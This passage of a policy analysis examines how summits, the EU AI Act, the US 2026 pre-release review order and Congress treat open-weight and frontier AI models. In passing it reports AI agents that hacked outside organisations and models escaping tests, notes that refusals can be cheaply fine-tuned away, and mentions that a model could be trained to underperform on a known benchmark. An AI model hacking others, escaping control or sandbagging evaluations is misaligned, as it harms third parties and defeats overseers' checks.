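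| Subject | Paris (2025) | New Delhi (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Global governance | A commitment to a global dialogue on governance and a scientific panel | The word "governance" does not appear |
| Market power | A priority to avoid "market concentration" | No mention |
| Rights | Human rights, gender equality and linguistic diversity | No mention |
| Safety | Praise for the Bletchley and Seoul summits and a note of their voluntary commitments | "Industry-led voluntary measures" on security |
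| Open source | A focus on open models, subject to national frameworks | Open-source applications, "where appropriate" |

These changes largely explain the American decision. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected centralised oversight in his speech in New Delhi and urged other countries to build on American technology. He could still endorse the declaration because it contained no plan for such oversight. The language on open models was probably not the obstacle in Paris, because the administration came out in favour of open models five months later.

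The British decision is harder to explain. The New Delhi Declaration deals with national security no better than the Paris statement did, and it contains less on governance. If those were the decisive objections in 2025, Britain should have refused again. The British government may have wanted to stay close to Washington both times, or it may have thought a text with so few commitments was no longer worth refusing.

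### Whether such general texts protect anyone

The declarations gained so many signatures by requiring almost nobody to change anything. A patient who receives the wrong dose from Plover could not rely on any of the six texts in court, and Plover's maker could continue as before without contradicting them. Nolan criticises the New Delhi signatories for calling for fair access to AI while ignoring how few countries and companies hold the computing power, data and expertise to build frontier models. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, complained that the summit's official results left out dangers, such as harm to children and AI that escapes human control, which people there had treated as more urgent than ever in informal conversations.

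The critics' best evidence is that the Paris statement does not mention the risk thresholds that ministers in Seoul had planned to identify. These were the points at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without further safeguards, and the ministers hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. They suggested measuring, among other things, whether a model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons and how well its safeguards resisted attack. Such thresholds would have helped a government decide which model weights a developer should not publish.

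Defenders of such declarations reply that shared wording prepares the way for later standards and laws. The computer scientist Stuart Russell took a similar view of a separate set of voluntary commitments that AI companies made in New Delhi, hoping that these, though modest, would start a process leading to binding international agreements. The companies agreed to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems, and to test the systems in more languages and cultural settings. Neither commitment concerns dangerous capabilities or the release of model weights.

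The OECD principles provide better evidence of influence. The OECD (2024) reported to a meeting of ministers that the drafters of both the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention adopted its updated definition of an "AI system". This affects the law because the definition helps decide which products the law covers. The OECD also traces the principles in British and Israeli policy and in the national strategies of South Korea, Italy, Lithuania and Türkiye.

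Some of the report's other evidence is weaker. The OECD was assessing its own work, and although its database contained 1,020 AI policy initiatives from 70 jurisdictions by January 2024, national officials had reported these themselves. Many governments would also have written AI policies anyway once the technology became important.

A definition is also easier to copy than a principle. A legislator can adopt the OECD's description of an AI system without deciding whether openness matters more than safety. To turn "strong security assurance" into a legal duty, a legislator would first have to make the choices that the APEC ministers avoided. The OECD's record therefore shows that careful shared wording can enter the law, but it is much weaker evidence that wording chosen to hide a disagreement will do so.

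The summits' plans for research have had clearer results than their principles. In Seoul, leaders backed public AI safety institutes and committed to using the International AI Safety Report to guide their policies. Britain's institute has since measured how far open models trail closed ones in hacking, and the report has become a common reference on the risks of open weights. Governments that want to set thresholds now have more evidence to base them on, although the evidence alone does not protect anyone.

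### Open weights in the US–China talks

Two governments can sometimes agree on more specific terms than 80 can. In May 2026, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to begin a dialogue on AI, and observers expected open models to come up. The September talks would confront "open-source risks", according to the headline of Li (2026) in *US-China AI rivalry, part 1*.

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommended a limited version of this. They wanted experts from both countries to discuss how to make open models more secure, which they called an unsolved technical problem. But they thought pressing China to restrict its open models would be a mistake, because China would see this as an attempt to hold back its industry, and the United States would be asking for limits it does not impose on its own developers.

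The American side had little interest in such limits anyway. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the talks, told Congress in mid-September that the United States needed more open-source models to compete with China. Revell (2026) reports in *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* that he also accused Chinese firms of distilling American closed models. A day later, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the United States was willing to discuss "shared risks".

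Bessent then met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York, where the United States proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). After Xi's state visit later that week, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. Neither *Urgent* (Xinhua, 2026) nor *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) mentions open weights among the results, though officials may have discussed them in private.

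Roytburg reports that Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council that week how a Chinese open model had helped his company fight off OpenAI's agents. The same week, Pakistan, a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization that China launched in July, warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

The incident channel could still matter for open weights, depending on what counts as an incident. Stan notes that the White House did not define the term. If the channel covers only attacks and accidents, a government will often have little to report about an open-weight model, because the developer does not see what people do with their copies. If it also covers the planned release of a model with dangerous capabilities, a warning could arrive while the developer still holds the only copy. Kratsios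 wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

In November, before the APEC leaders' summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). For open models, the most useful methods to exchange would be those for testing what a model can do after someone removes its safeguards. Sharing those methods would not require either government to stop a developer from publishing a model that failed the tests.

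## The European Union: fewer duties for open models below a risk threshold

The European Union's AI Act carries fines, so it has to specify who must do what, whereas the ministers in Chengdu could leave "strong security assurance" undefined. The Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires less paperwork from developers of open models than from developers of closed ones, on the theory that outsiders can examine what open developers have published. Open developers must still respect copyright, and they lose the concession if their model is powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk".

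The Act has separate rules for AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot, and for the general-purpose models inside them. It does not apply to a system released under a free and open-source licence unless the system is high-risk, does something the Act prohibits, or has a transparency duty. A chatbot's maker, for example, must make sure people are told that they are talking to a machine. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, lending and medicine, so a free program that used Plover to calculate children's doses would probably qualify. These exceptions cover most of the systems that could seriously hurt somebody, so the exemption mainly helps hobbyists and the makers of ordinary tools.

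### What an open-source provider is spared

The rules for models apply to the "provider", roughly the company that first puts a model on the EU market under its own name, even if the model is free. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are not binding, but they explain how the Commission, the EU's executive, will enforce the Act. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

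The provider of such a model must document how it trained and tested the model, and give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It must also give downstream developers the information they need to build on the model, and appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere. An open-source provider does not have to do any of this.

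Providers of open models below the threshold must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting authors and publishers who have opted out of having their works mined for data. They must also publish a summary of the training content. The Commission keeps these duties because an open licence does not necessarily reveal much about the data. This is a good reason, but it also weakens the case for the rest of the exemption. Legislators assumed that publishing the weights and information about the model's architecture and use ensures a high level of transparency, but these do not show how the developer tested the model, which the waived documentation would include.

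The exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk, meaning its advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm, for example to public health or security. According to the Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 104*, an open licence is then not enough to exempt the provider. Publishing the weights may make some documents unnecessary, but testing is still needed to find out whether the model helps people make weapons.

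### The tests for licences and payment

A licence qualifies only if anyone may obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model for free, as Apache 2.0 allows. The European Commission rejects licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, require a separate agreement for certain commercial uses, or add conditions once a product exceeds a set number of users. The extra terms for large companies disqualify Meta's Llama licence and almost certainly Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3.

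The Commission lets providers of open models impose more safety restrictions than the Open Source Initiative does. A provider may check users' identities before they download a model. It may also forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate and do not discriminate. BLOOM's use restrictions might therefore be acceptable to the Commission, even though the Initiative's definition rules them out. But allowing such restrictions is hard to reconcile with another passage in the Commission's guidelines, under which a licence should restrict use only to ensure attribution and comparable terms for later versions. Given this uncertainty, a cautious provider would keep its safety terms narrow.

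The payment test limits how the provider makes money from the model, but not how much its users earn from it. The provider may not charge for the model, require users to buy support, or offer the model only on its own website in return for payment or advertising. Collecting personal data in exchange for access also counts as payment, unless the data are used only to keep the model secure. The provider may charge for optional services, including premium versions with extra features. So a company can apparently publish weights under Apache 2.0, sell hosted access to the same model, and keep the exemption.

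### Models that are open in name only

Gary Marcus argues that open-weight models benefit unfairly from open source's reputation, and the exemption may seem to reward them for it. This criticism mostly fails for licences, since neither Llama nor K3 gets any relief. It is stronger for data and code, because a provider can qualify without publishing its training code or dataset. Many exempt models would therefore be only "Open Weights AI" in the G7's vocabulary.

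The exemption is a modest reward for openness, but it removes the duty to produce documents that matter for accountability. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba publish model weights yet have low transparency scores, which shows that a company can release weights without being open about everything else. Legislators could have made the exemption conditional on publishing a test report, which would take little extra work for a developer that had tested its model properly.

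The Act has no separate penalty for calling a model "open-source" when its licence fails the test. The company must meet the full set of duties, and the Commission can fine it if it doesn't. Other EU laws address the claim itself. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids misleading consumers, and another directive protects businesses from misleading advertising. If a hosting start-up chose K3 because Moonshot's press release called it "open-source", then discovered that it needed Moonshot's permission to grow, it might have a complaint, though a court could find that it should have read the licence.

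### The arithmetic of the threshold

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total. For many language models, the usual estimate of training compute, C, is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and four when the training program works out how to correct it. For two models trained on 15 trillion tokens, this gives:

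- 70 billion parameters: 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴
- 405 billion parameters: 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵

The smaller model stays more than a third below the threshold, and the larger one is at more than three times the threshold.

| Duty | 70 billion, qualifying licence | 70 billion, closed or other licence | 405 billion, any licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy and summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
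| Documentation for the AI Office and downstream developers | No | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is based elsewhere | No | Yes | Yes |
| Notifying the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Testing for and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

Meta released Llama 3.1 in both sizes in 2024. The smaller version belongs in the middle column because of its licence. Meta has until August 2027 to comply for both versions, as do other providers for models released before August 2025.

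A 70-billion-parameter model would reach the threshold after training on about 24 trillion tokens. The computing used for fine-tuning before release also counts, as does the computing used to generate training data that the developer keeps private, including discarded samples.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan their computing in advance, so the notice can be due before training begins. For an open model, this may be the most valuable duty, because it applies while the developer still holds the only copy.

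The provider can argue that its model is an exception because it is less capable than the most advanced models. It cannot use the model's safeguards to support this argument, which is sensible for open models because users can remove the safeguards.

### Whether compute measures danger

DeepSeek's V3, the basis of its R1 model, shows that the threshold can miss highly capable models. According to DeepSeek's technical report, V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Only the parameters in use count towards the estimate of training compute, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations, a third of the threshold. Yet R1 came close to the best American models in early 2025.

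Distillation creates a larger gap, because a developer that trains a model on a stronger one's outputs does not have to count the computing that went into the stronger model. It could therefore copy many abilities of a model far above the threshold into one well below it. The threshold can also cover models that no longer matter much, since a model trained with that much computing power in 2024 is far behind today's best. Comparing models with the most advanced ones addresses this, but the Commission expects that standard to rise over time, so a model could stop qualifying as a systemic risk without becoming any less dangerous.

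The European Commission concedes that compute is "an imperfect proxy", but it is a single number that a developer can estimate before training, when there is no model to test yet. The Commission can also change the threshold, or designate a model below it as a systemic risk because of the model's capabilities or reach.

A compute threshold is reasonable for closed models because, if one turns out to be more dangerous than its compute suggested, the Commission can designate it and its provider can add safeguards. But the provider's extra duties begin only when the Commission informs it of the designation, and by then people may have been downloading an open model for months. Compute is useful for deciding which models to examine early, but a rule for open weights also needs a capability test that does not depend on compute.

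### The Code of Practice

Providers can show that they meet their duties by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Providers that do not follow the Code must demonstrate compliance in another way and may face more requests for information.

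Under the safety chapter, the provider of a systemic-risk model first writes a framework that defines risk levels and how the provider will respond to each. The provider must consider at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. It then tests the model, usually with help from outside evaluators, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and reports to the AI Office. It must also protect the weights from theft, and track and report serious incidents.

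The measures taken before release work well for open models, but most of the later ones, such as filters, monitoring and account bans, protect only the copies that the provider runs. The Code therefore calls for safeguards that withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the provider releases the model. An open-weight developer could hardly meet this requirement with trained refusals alone. It could filter dangerous material out of the training data, show that the model's risks are acceptable even without refusals, or keep the weights private at first, which the Code lists as a possible measure.

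The duty to protect the weights from theft ends when the provider publishes them. It also does not cover a closed model that is less capable than a published one, and the American AI Diffusion Rule has a similar exemption. An open-weight provider has to rely mostly on user reports, public forums and software repositories to learn about incidents. The provider can publish without the AI Office's approval and sets its own limits for acceptable risk.

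### When a downstream developer becomes a provider

A hospital that fine-tunes Plover for its own patients does not normally take on the duties of Plover's maker. The European Commission treats a downstream developer as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the modification must use more than a third of the original training compute. That threshold would be 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations for the 70-billion-parameter model and 1.2 × 10²⁵ for the larger one.

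If the developer cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold. For an ordinary general-purpose model, that is about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a sixtieth of the limit for a 70-billion-parameter model whose compute is known. A small company that modifies a poorly documented model could therefore become a provider after using much less compute, which is another reason to want documentation from open-source developers.

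The new provider of an ordinary model needs to document only its own changes. If the original posed systemic risk, the modified version does too, and the new provider must notify the Commission and meet the safety duties.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications come near these limits. Removing a model's refusals takes far too little computing to do so. The one-third rule is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that removing refusals changes the systemic risk, but it would first have to find whoever removed them.

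### Europe's dependence on foreign models

The same rules affect Europe's "digital sovereignty", its ability to use important technology without depending on foreign companies or governments. Running open-weight models on local machines reduces that dependence, but most of the capable ones are Chinese, and the strongest may well pose systemic risk under the Act.

A foreign developer can avoid the duties by clearly excluding the EU from its model's distribution and use. If a European company builds the model into a product for the EU market anyway, the Commission treats that company as the provider, so the company would have to document training it never saw. Strict duties could therefore leave Europeans with fewer open models, although they also give European buyers more information about the models that remain.

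European developers face the same threshold. The Commission has promised "particular consideration" to companies releasing their first systemic-risk model. This may help newcomers with deadlines, but it won't cover the cost of the computers they need.

### Liability for open-source software

A patient who received the wrong dose is not entitled to compensation under the AI Act, but may be under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect, the causal link or both, a court can presume what the patient has shown to be likely.

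The Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a university published Plover's weights as a research project, the patient normally could not sue the university under the Directive. But if a company built those weights into clinic software and sold it, the patient could sue the company for a defect that was already in the weights. This gives the patient someone to claim against, but the company might have to pay for harm caused by a badly scanned table it had never seen.

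The position of a business that publishes weights is less clear. Charging for software is a commercial activity, and so is supplying it in return for personal data, unless the data are used only to improve security, compatibility or interoperability. Giving software away can be commercial too. A company that gives away Plover's weights and earns money from hosting might keep its exemption under the AI Act and still be liable for the wrong dose. The Directive's preamble also describes open-source software as having openly shared source code and does not mention model weights, so courts may have to decide whether publishing weights alone is enough to qualify as open source.

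### The 2026 amendments and the first investigations

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July without changing the threshold or the open-source exemption for models. It postponed the main duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and lending from August 2026 to December 2027. It also postponed those for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. Until these duties apply, a hospital using Plover has less protection from the Act than legislators originally planned.

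When the postponed rules take effect, anyone who supplies a model for a high-risk system will need a written agreement with the system's maker about the information and technical help they will provide. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. The amendments add fines for breaking the agreement requirement. This requirement suits a company that sells access to Plover, but it is much harder to apply when a stranger downloads the weights, since the two sides may never have been in contact.

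The amendments also ban AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban applies from 2 December 2026 and has no open-source exception. It covers systems intended for this purpose, as well as systems that lack reasonable safeguards and foreseeably produce such material without significant technical modification. If people get around the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, and the legislators name open-source releases as an example. The ban's effect on open models will depend largely on whether removing a safeguard by fine-tuning counts as a significant modification. If it does, the provider of an image model could comply even though others can easily modify the model to produce the banned material.

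The Commission's powers over providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models, require providers to reduce risks and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. The amendments require "adequate resources" for the AI Office but set no figure.

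*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company blog post. The Commission has since opened channels for whistleblowers and for complaints from the public and downstream developers. In September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). The Commission could order the provider of an open-weight model to stop distributing it, but the provider could not retrieve copies already downloaded.

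The EU is first using these powers on closed developers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, and that it was uncertain whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market. But the Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run, and that some internal uses count as placing it on the market. If the exclusion covers these tests, it would also cover those an open-weight developer runs before releasing a model, when the Commission could still prevent the release.

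## The United States: support for open models and pre-release review of closed ones

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act. Its policy on open weights comes from a few state laws and from federal reports, plans and presidential orders, which the next administration can discard. The Biden and Trump administrations both declined to restrict open weights. In 2026 the Trump administration began reviewing the strongest closed models before release, but reportedly left open ones out.

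### From monitoring open weights to encouraging them

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study the risks and benefits of publishing model weights. One of its agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), gathered 332 public comments and published its report in July 2024. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) considers three policies: restricting the weights, monitoring them while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting openness. NTIA chose monitoring because it thought the evidence could not show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

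The study covered large general models that might, for example, evade human control, automate hacking or help non-experts make weapons. It included such models even if their developers had added safeguards. NTIA wanted the government to collect evidence through research and, if appropriate, compulsory audits. Officials would then evaluate the evidence, partly by measuring how long open models take to match closed ones, and could restrict access if the risks had grown.

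CAISI did some of that monitoring in 2026, when its tests of Zhipu's models measured this kind of lag. But NTIA left the thresholds for a restriction to later work. It also admitted that evidence of a serious risk might appear only after a developer had released a model with the dangerous ability, which would be too late for open weights.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, signed by Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio, went beyond NTIA's neutrality and encouraged open models. It described them as useful to start-ups, researchers, and businesses and governments with data too sensitive to send to a closed provider. It also argued that open models might become global standards, which gave the United States a geopolitical reason to want them to be American. The plan left release decisions to developers and proposed help such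 as easier access to computing power. It assigned CAISI to evaluate leading models for national security risks but set no level of risk at which a developer should keep the weights private.

### The order of 2 June 2026, step by step

Models that could find and exploit software flaws led the administration to reconsider its dislike of regulation. Trump cancelled a signing event planned for 21 May because he disliked the draft, and told reporters he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China, according to PBS. He signed a revised order on 2 June without a ceremony. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

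1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of how good AI models are at hacking, and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency, decides which models reach that level, after consulting White House and cybersecurity officials.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing qualifies.
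4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together select those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore come before the release to partners, not the public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partner stage may last, so the public launch could come well over a month after the government first sees the model.

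The benchmark covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological virus but was poor at breaking into computers would not qualify, although the case for checking models before release is strongest in biology.

Developers take part voluntarily, and the order sets no penalties for staying out. It explicitly does not authorize any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. But in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warned clients of the law firm Skadden that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners themselves. They still considered the American approach comparatively light-touch, and saw some continuity with the voluntary testing commitments that the Biden White House obtained in 2023.

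### Two interventions in June

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Americans lost access to both models too, probably because a company that serves the public through an app cannot easily check every user's nationality. Anthropic restored access to both models on 1 July.

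The legal basis was weak. Under American export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner counts as an export even inside the United States. The Harvard Law Review essay on the case points out that someone with access to a model has only potential access to outputs it has not yet generated, and the Commerce Department's export bureau has said that potential access is not a release. The department could in principle have listed the models themselves as controlled items, but the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created the category for weights, was abandoned.

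Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision entirely arbitrary. It apparently followed a report from Amazon of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards, rather than a formal test against an agreed threshold. The government was already on bad terms with Anthropic, so outsiders could not tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked. A published threshold would have made the officials' motives much easier to judge.

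The second intervention came before a release. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the federal government. For customers, this was much less disruptive than losing a model they had already built into their products. But the agencies still had five weeks to finish designing the framework meant to govern such releases.

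### Who the finished framework covers

Officials presented the framework to leading AI companies at the White House on 4 August. Ramkumar reported that the framework applied only to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities (*White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to work with the government, while Meta and SpaceX might not. The Chinese news site 观察者网 relayed a Bloomberg report that Chinese open-weight models would not have to undergo US safety tests either (*硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试*, 2026).

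Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that officials told companies to submit models that were nearly ready for launch. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments that log all access, and the company's own employees might be unable to use them freely. This could reduce the risk from unreleased models, which many rules miss. The model behind the attack on Hugging Face, for example, was one that OpenAI had not released. However, a source told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".

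The order does not mention open weights, so officials chose the exemption while designing the framework. Their public comments suggest why. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said the government wanted to support American open-source AI, and that a regulatory regime would be out of date within 48 hours of any process being completed. Most of the industry had also just signed the July letter against early restrictions. The exemption was a defeat for Dario Amodei, who had asked for mandatory tests of both open and closed models.

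According to Nolan, some makers of open models did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily, and feared that customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". Smaller labs also worried that a few dominant companies were shaping the rules in private. An optional review with published criteria might have served these developers better, because it would have let them earn the same mark of approval.

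A company whose new model is close to the threshold could also avoid the review by publishing the weights, the one form of release it cannot reverse. Few companies would give away an expensive model just to save a month, but it is odd for a safety process to be stricter when a developer keeps more control. Xinhua reported that exempt models might face review later if their abilities improved sharply. That could help with a developer's next model, but not with one it had already published.

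### Whether voluntary review amounts to licensing

In law, a licence is a permission without which an act is illegal, and the United States requires no such permission for AI models. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system, because the order invoked no statute that would allow one, and that courts would quickly stop an attempt.

Critics on both left and right think the legal definition doesn't reflect what happened. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the framework "voluntary" in name only. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, complained of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* notes that within weeks of the order the government had shaped the release terms of two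 of the most powerful models.

The government's own records partly support the critics. They include 28 messages to AI labs, mostly emails, identifying the partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. The first is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI's announcement and more than a month before the framework was complete. The last is dated 17 September. For almost three months, therefore, officials were deciding who could use unreleased models. Industry executives also told Ramkumar that bypassing the review would be risky, particularly if someone found a safety problem afterwards.

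The companies may have cooperated without being coerced, however. OpenAI and Anthropic want government contracts, and after their models broke into other organisations' systems over the summer, both had reason to want an official check they could point to. The two clearest cases of pressure also predate the finished framework. How voluntary the system is will remain unclear until a company refuses review and releases its model anyway, and none is known to have tried.

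For the few companies whose models are the most capable at hacking, the arrangement is nevertheless much closer to licensing than the disclaimer suggests. The government has already taken a model off the market, so these companies know it can. They also lack protections that a licensing law would normally give them, such as a published standard, written reasons and an appeal. The arrangement is not licensing for other developers, including all open-weight developers.

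Some supporters of stronger rules see the order as a start. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order rejects a Food and Drug Administration for AI but builds what a mandatory system would need, a government benchmark for identifying when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Congress could later attach legal duties to such a benchmark. Supreme Court rulings would leave Congress only a narrow legal path to cover open weights, as Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*.

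### A framework that only the companies can read

The administration has not published the framework. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and a White House official told reporters that the lack of classification "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, sets out its complaint that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress or the public. Protect Democracy supports rigorous testing of frontier models, but says this administration has a record of playing companies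 off against each other and retaliating against those that resist, so the public should not have to assume that it is acting in good faith.

The two sides reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. On 30 October the government nevertheless withheld everything it had found, which came to 30 records and 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists what they are:

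| Record | Pages | Main reasons for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security; cybersecurity information law; internal deliberation |
| A draft executive order of 24 May, which discusses legal authority | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI labs about trusted partners | 46 | National security; cybersecurity information law; commercial confidentiality |

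The national security exemption protects only information that the government has properly classified. The refusal therefore seems inconsistent with the official's remark in August, which implied that the framework was unclassified. It may still be lawful, because officials can classify a document after someone requests it, under stricter conditions.

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them, and a foreign government could learn which attacks worry the NSA most. These reasons apply much less to the procedure, the legal authority or a company's right to object. It is harder to justify publishing the names of the trusted partners, because attackers could target organisations known to have early access to a powerful hacking model. The government could still publish the criteria for choosing them.

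Secrecy also makes the review less able to build trust. When Anthropic alone chose who could use Mythos Preview, critics complained that a private company was deciding whose systems to defend first. The government now shares that decision, but a hospital left off the list still cannot find out why. A buyer who hears that officials have reviewed a model does not know what they tested or whether it passed. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) adds that outsiders do not know whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's AI Security Institute could lose early access to American models, and the public would lose one of its few independent sources of test results.

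Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants stronger federal rules, said, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Its *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which the Center for Democracy and Technology also signed, warned that the lack of accountability would probably reduce public trust in the government.

### The House report on Chinese models

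While the White House exempted open models, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party were investigating Chinese ones. The committees began in April 2026 and published their findings on 20 November. They questioned three American companies about their use of Chinese open-weight models (Bot Mutiny, *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says*, 2026).

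Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One assistant handles about 80,000 interactions with guests and hosts a day, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had spent at least $5,000 on computing and serving for each of 25 Chinese model families, its threshold for more than trivial use. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship model Composer 2 on a Moonshot model. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

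The committees reached five main findings:

- American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of that use is hard to track. Chinese models made up 41% of a year's downloads on the leading site for open models.
- Low prices, easy customisation and good performance explain the demand. In the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.
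- Much of China's apparent progress depends on copying. In September, three US security agencies assessed that six leading Chinese developers had distilled American models on an industrial scale.
- The Chinese government deliberately uses open release, state support and low prices to make other countries dependent.
- The risks are growing as the models improve, and ordinary tests may miss some of them. Some Chinese models, for instance, wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects.

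The chairmen compare the situation to Huawei and ZTE, whose cheap equipment spread through American phone networks until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. They think models may be a worse problem, because a company can rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin, as Cursor did.

The comparison is weaker on the difficulty of removal. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but it could switch most other uses almost immediately. Replacing a model usually means changing software and repeating tests, whereas replacing telecom equipment can mean sending engineers to thousands of phone masts. Airbnb and DoorDash had also never paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one, so no supplier could end their service.

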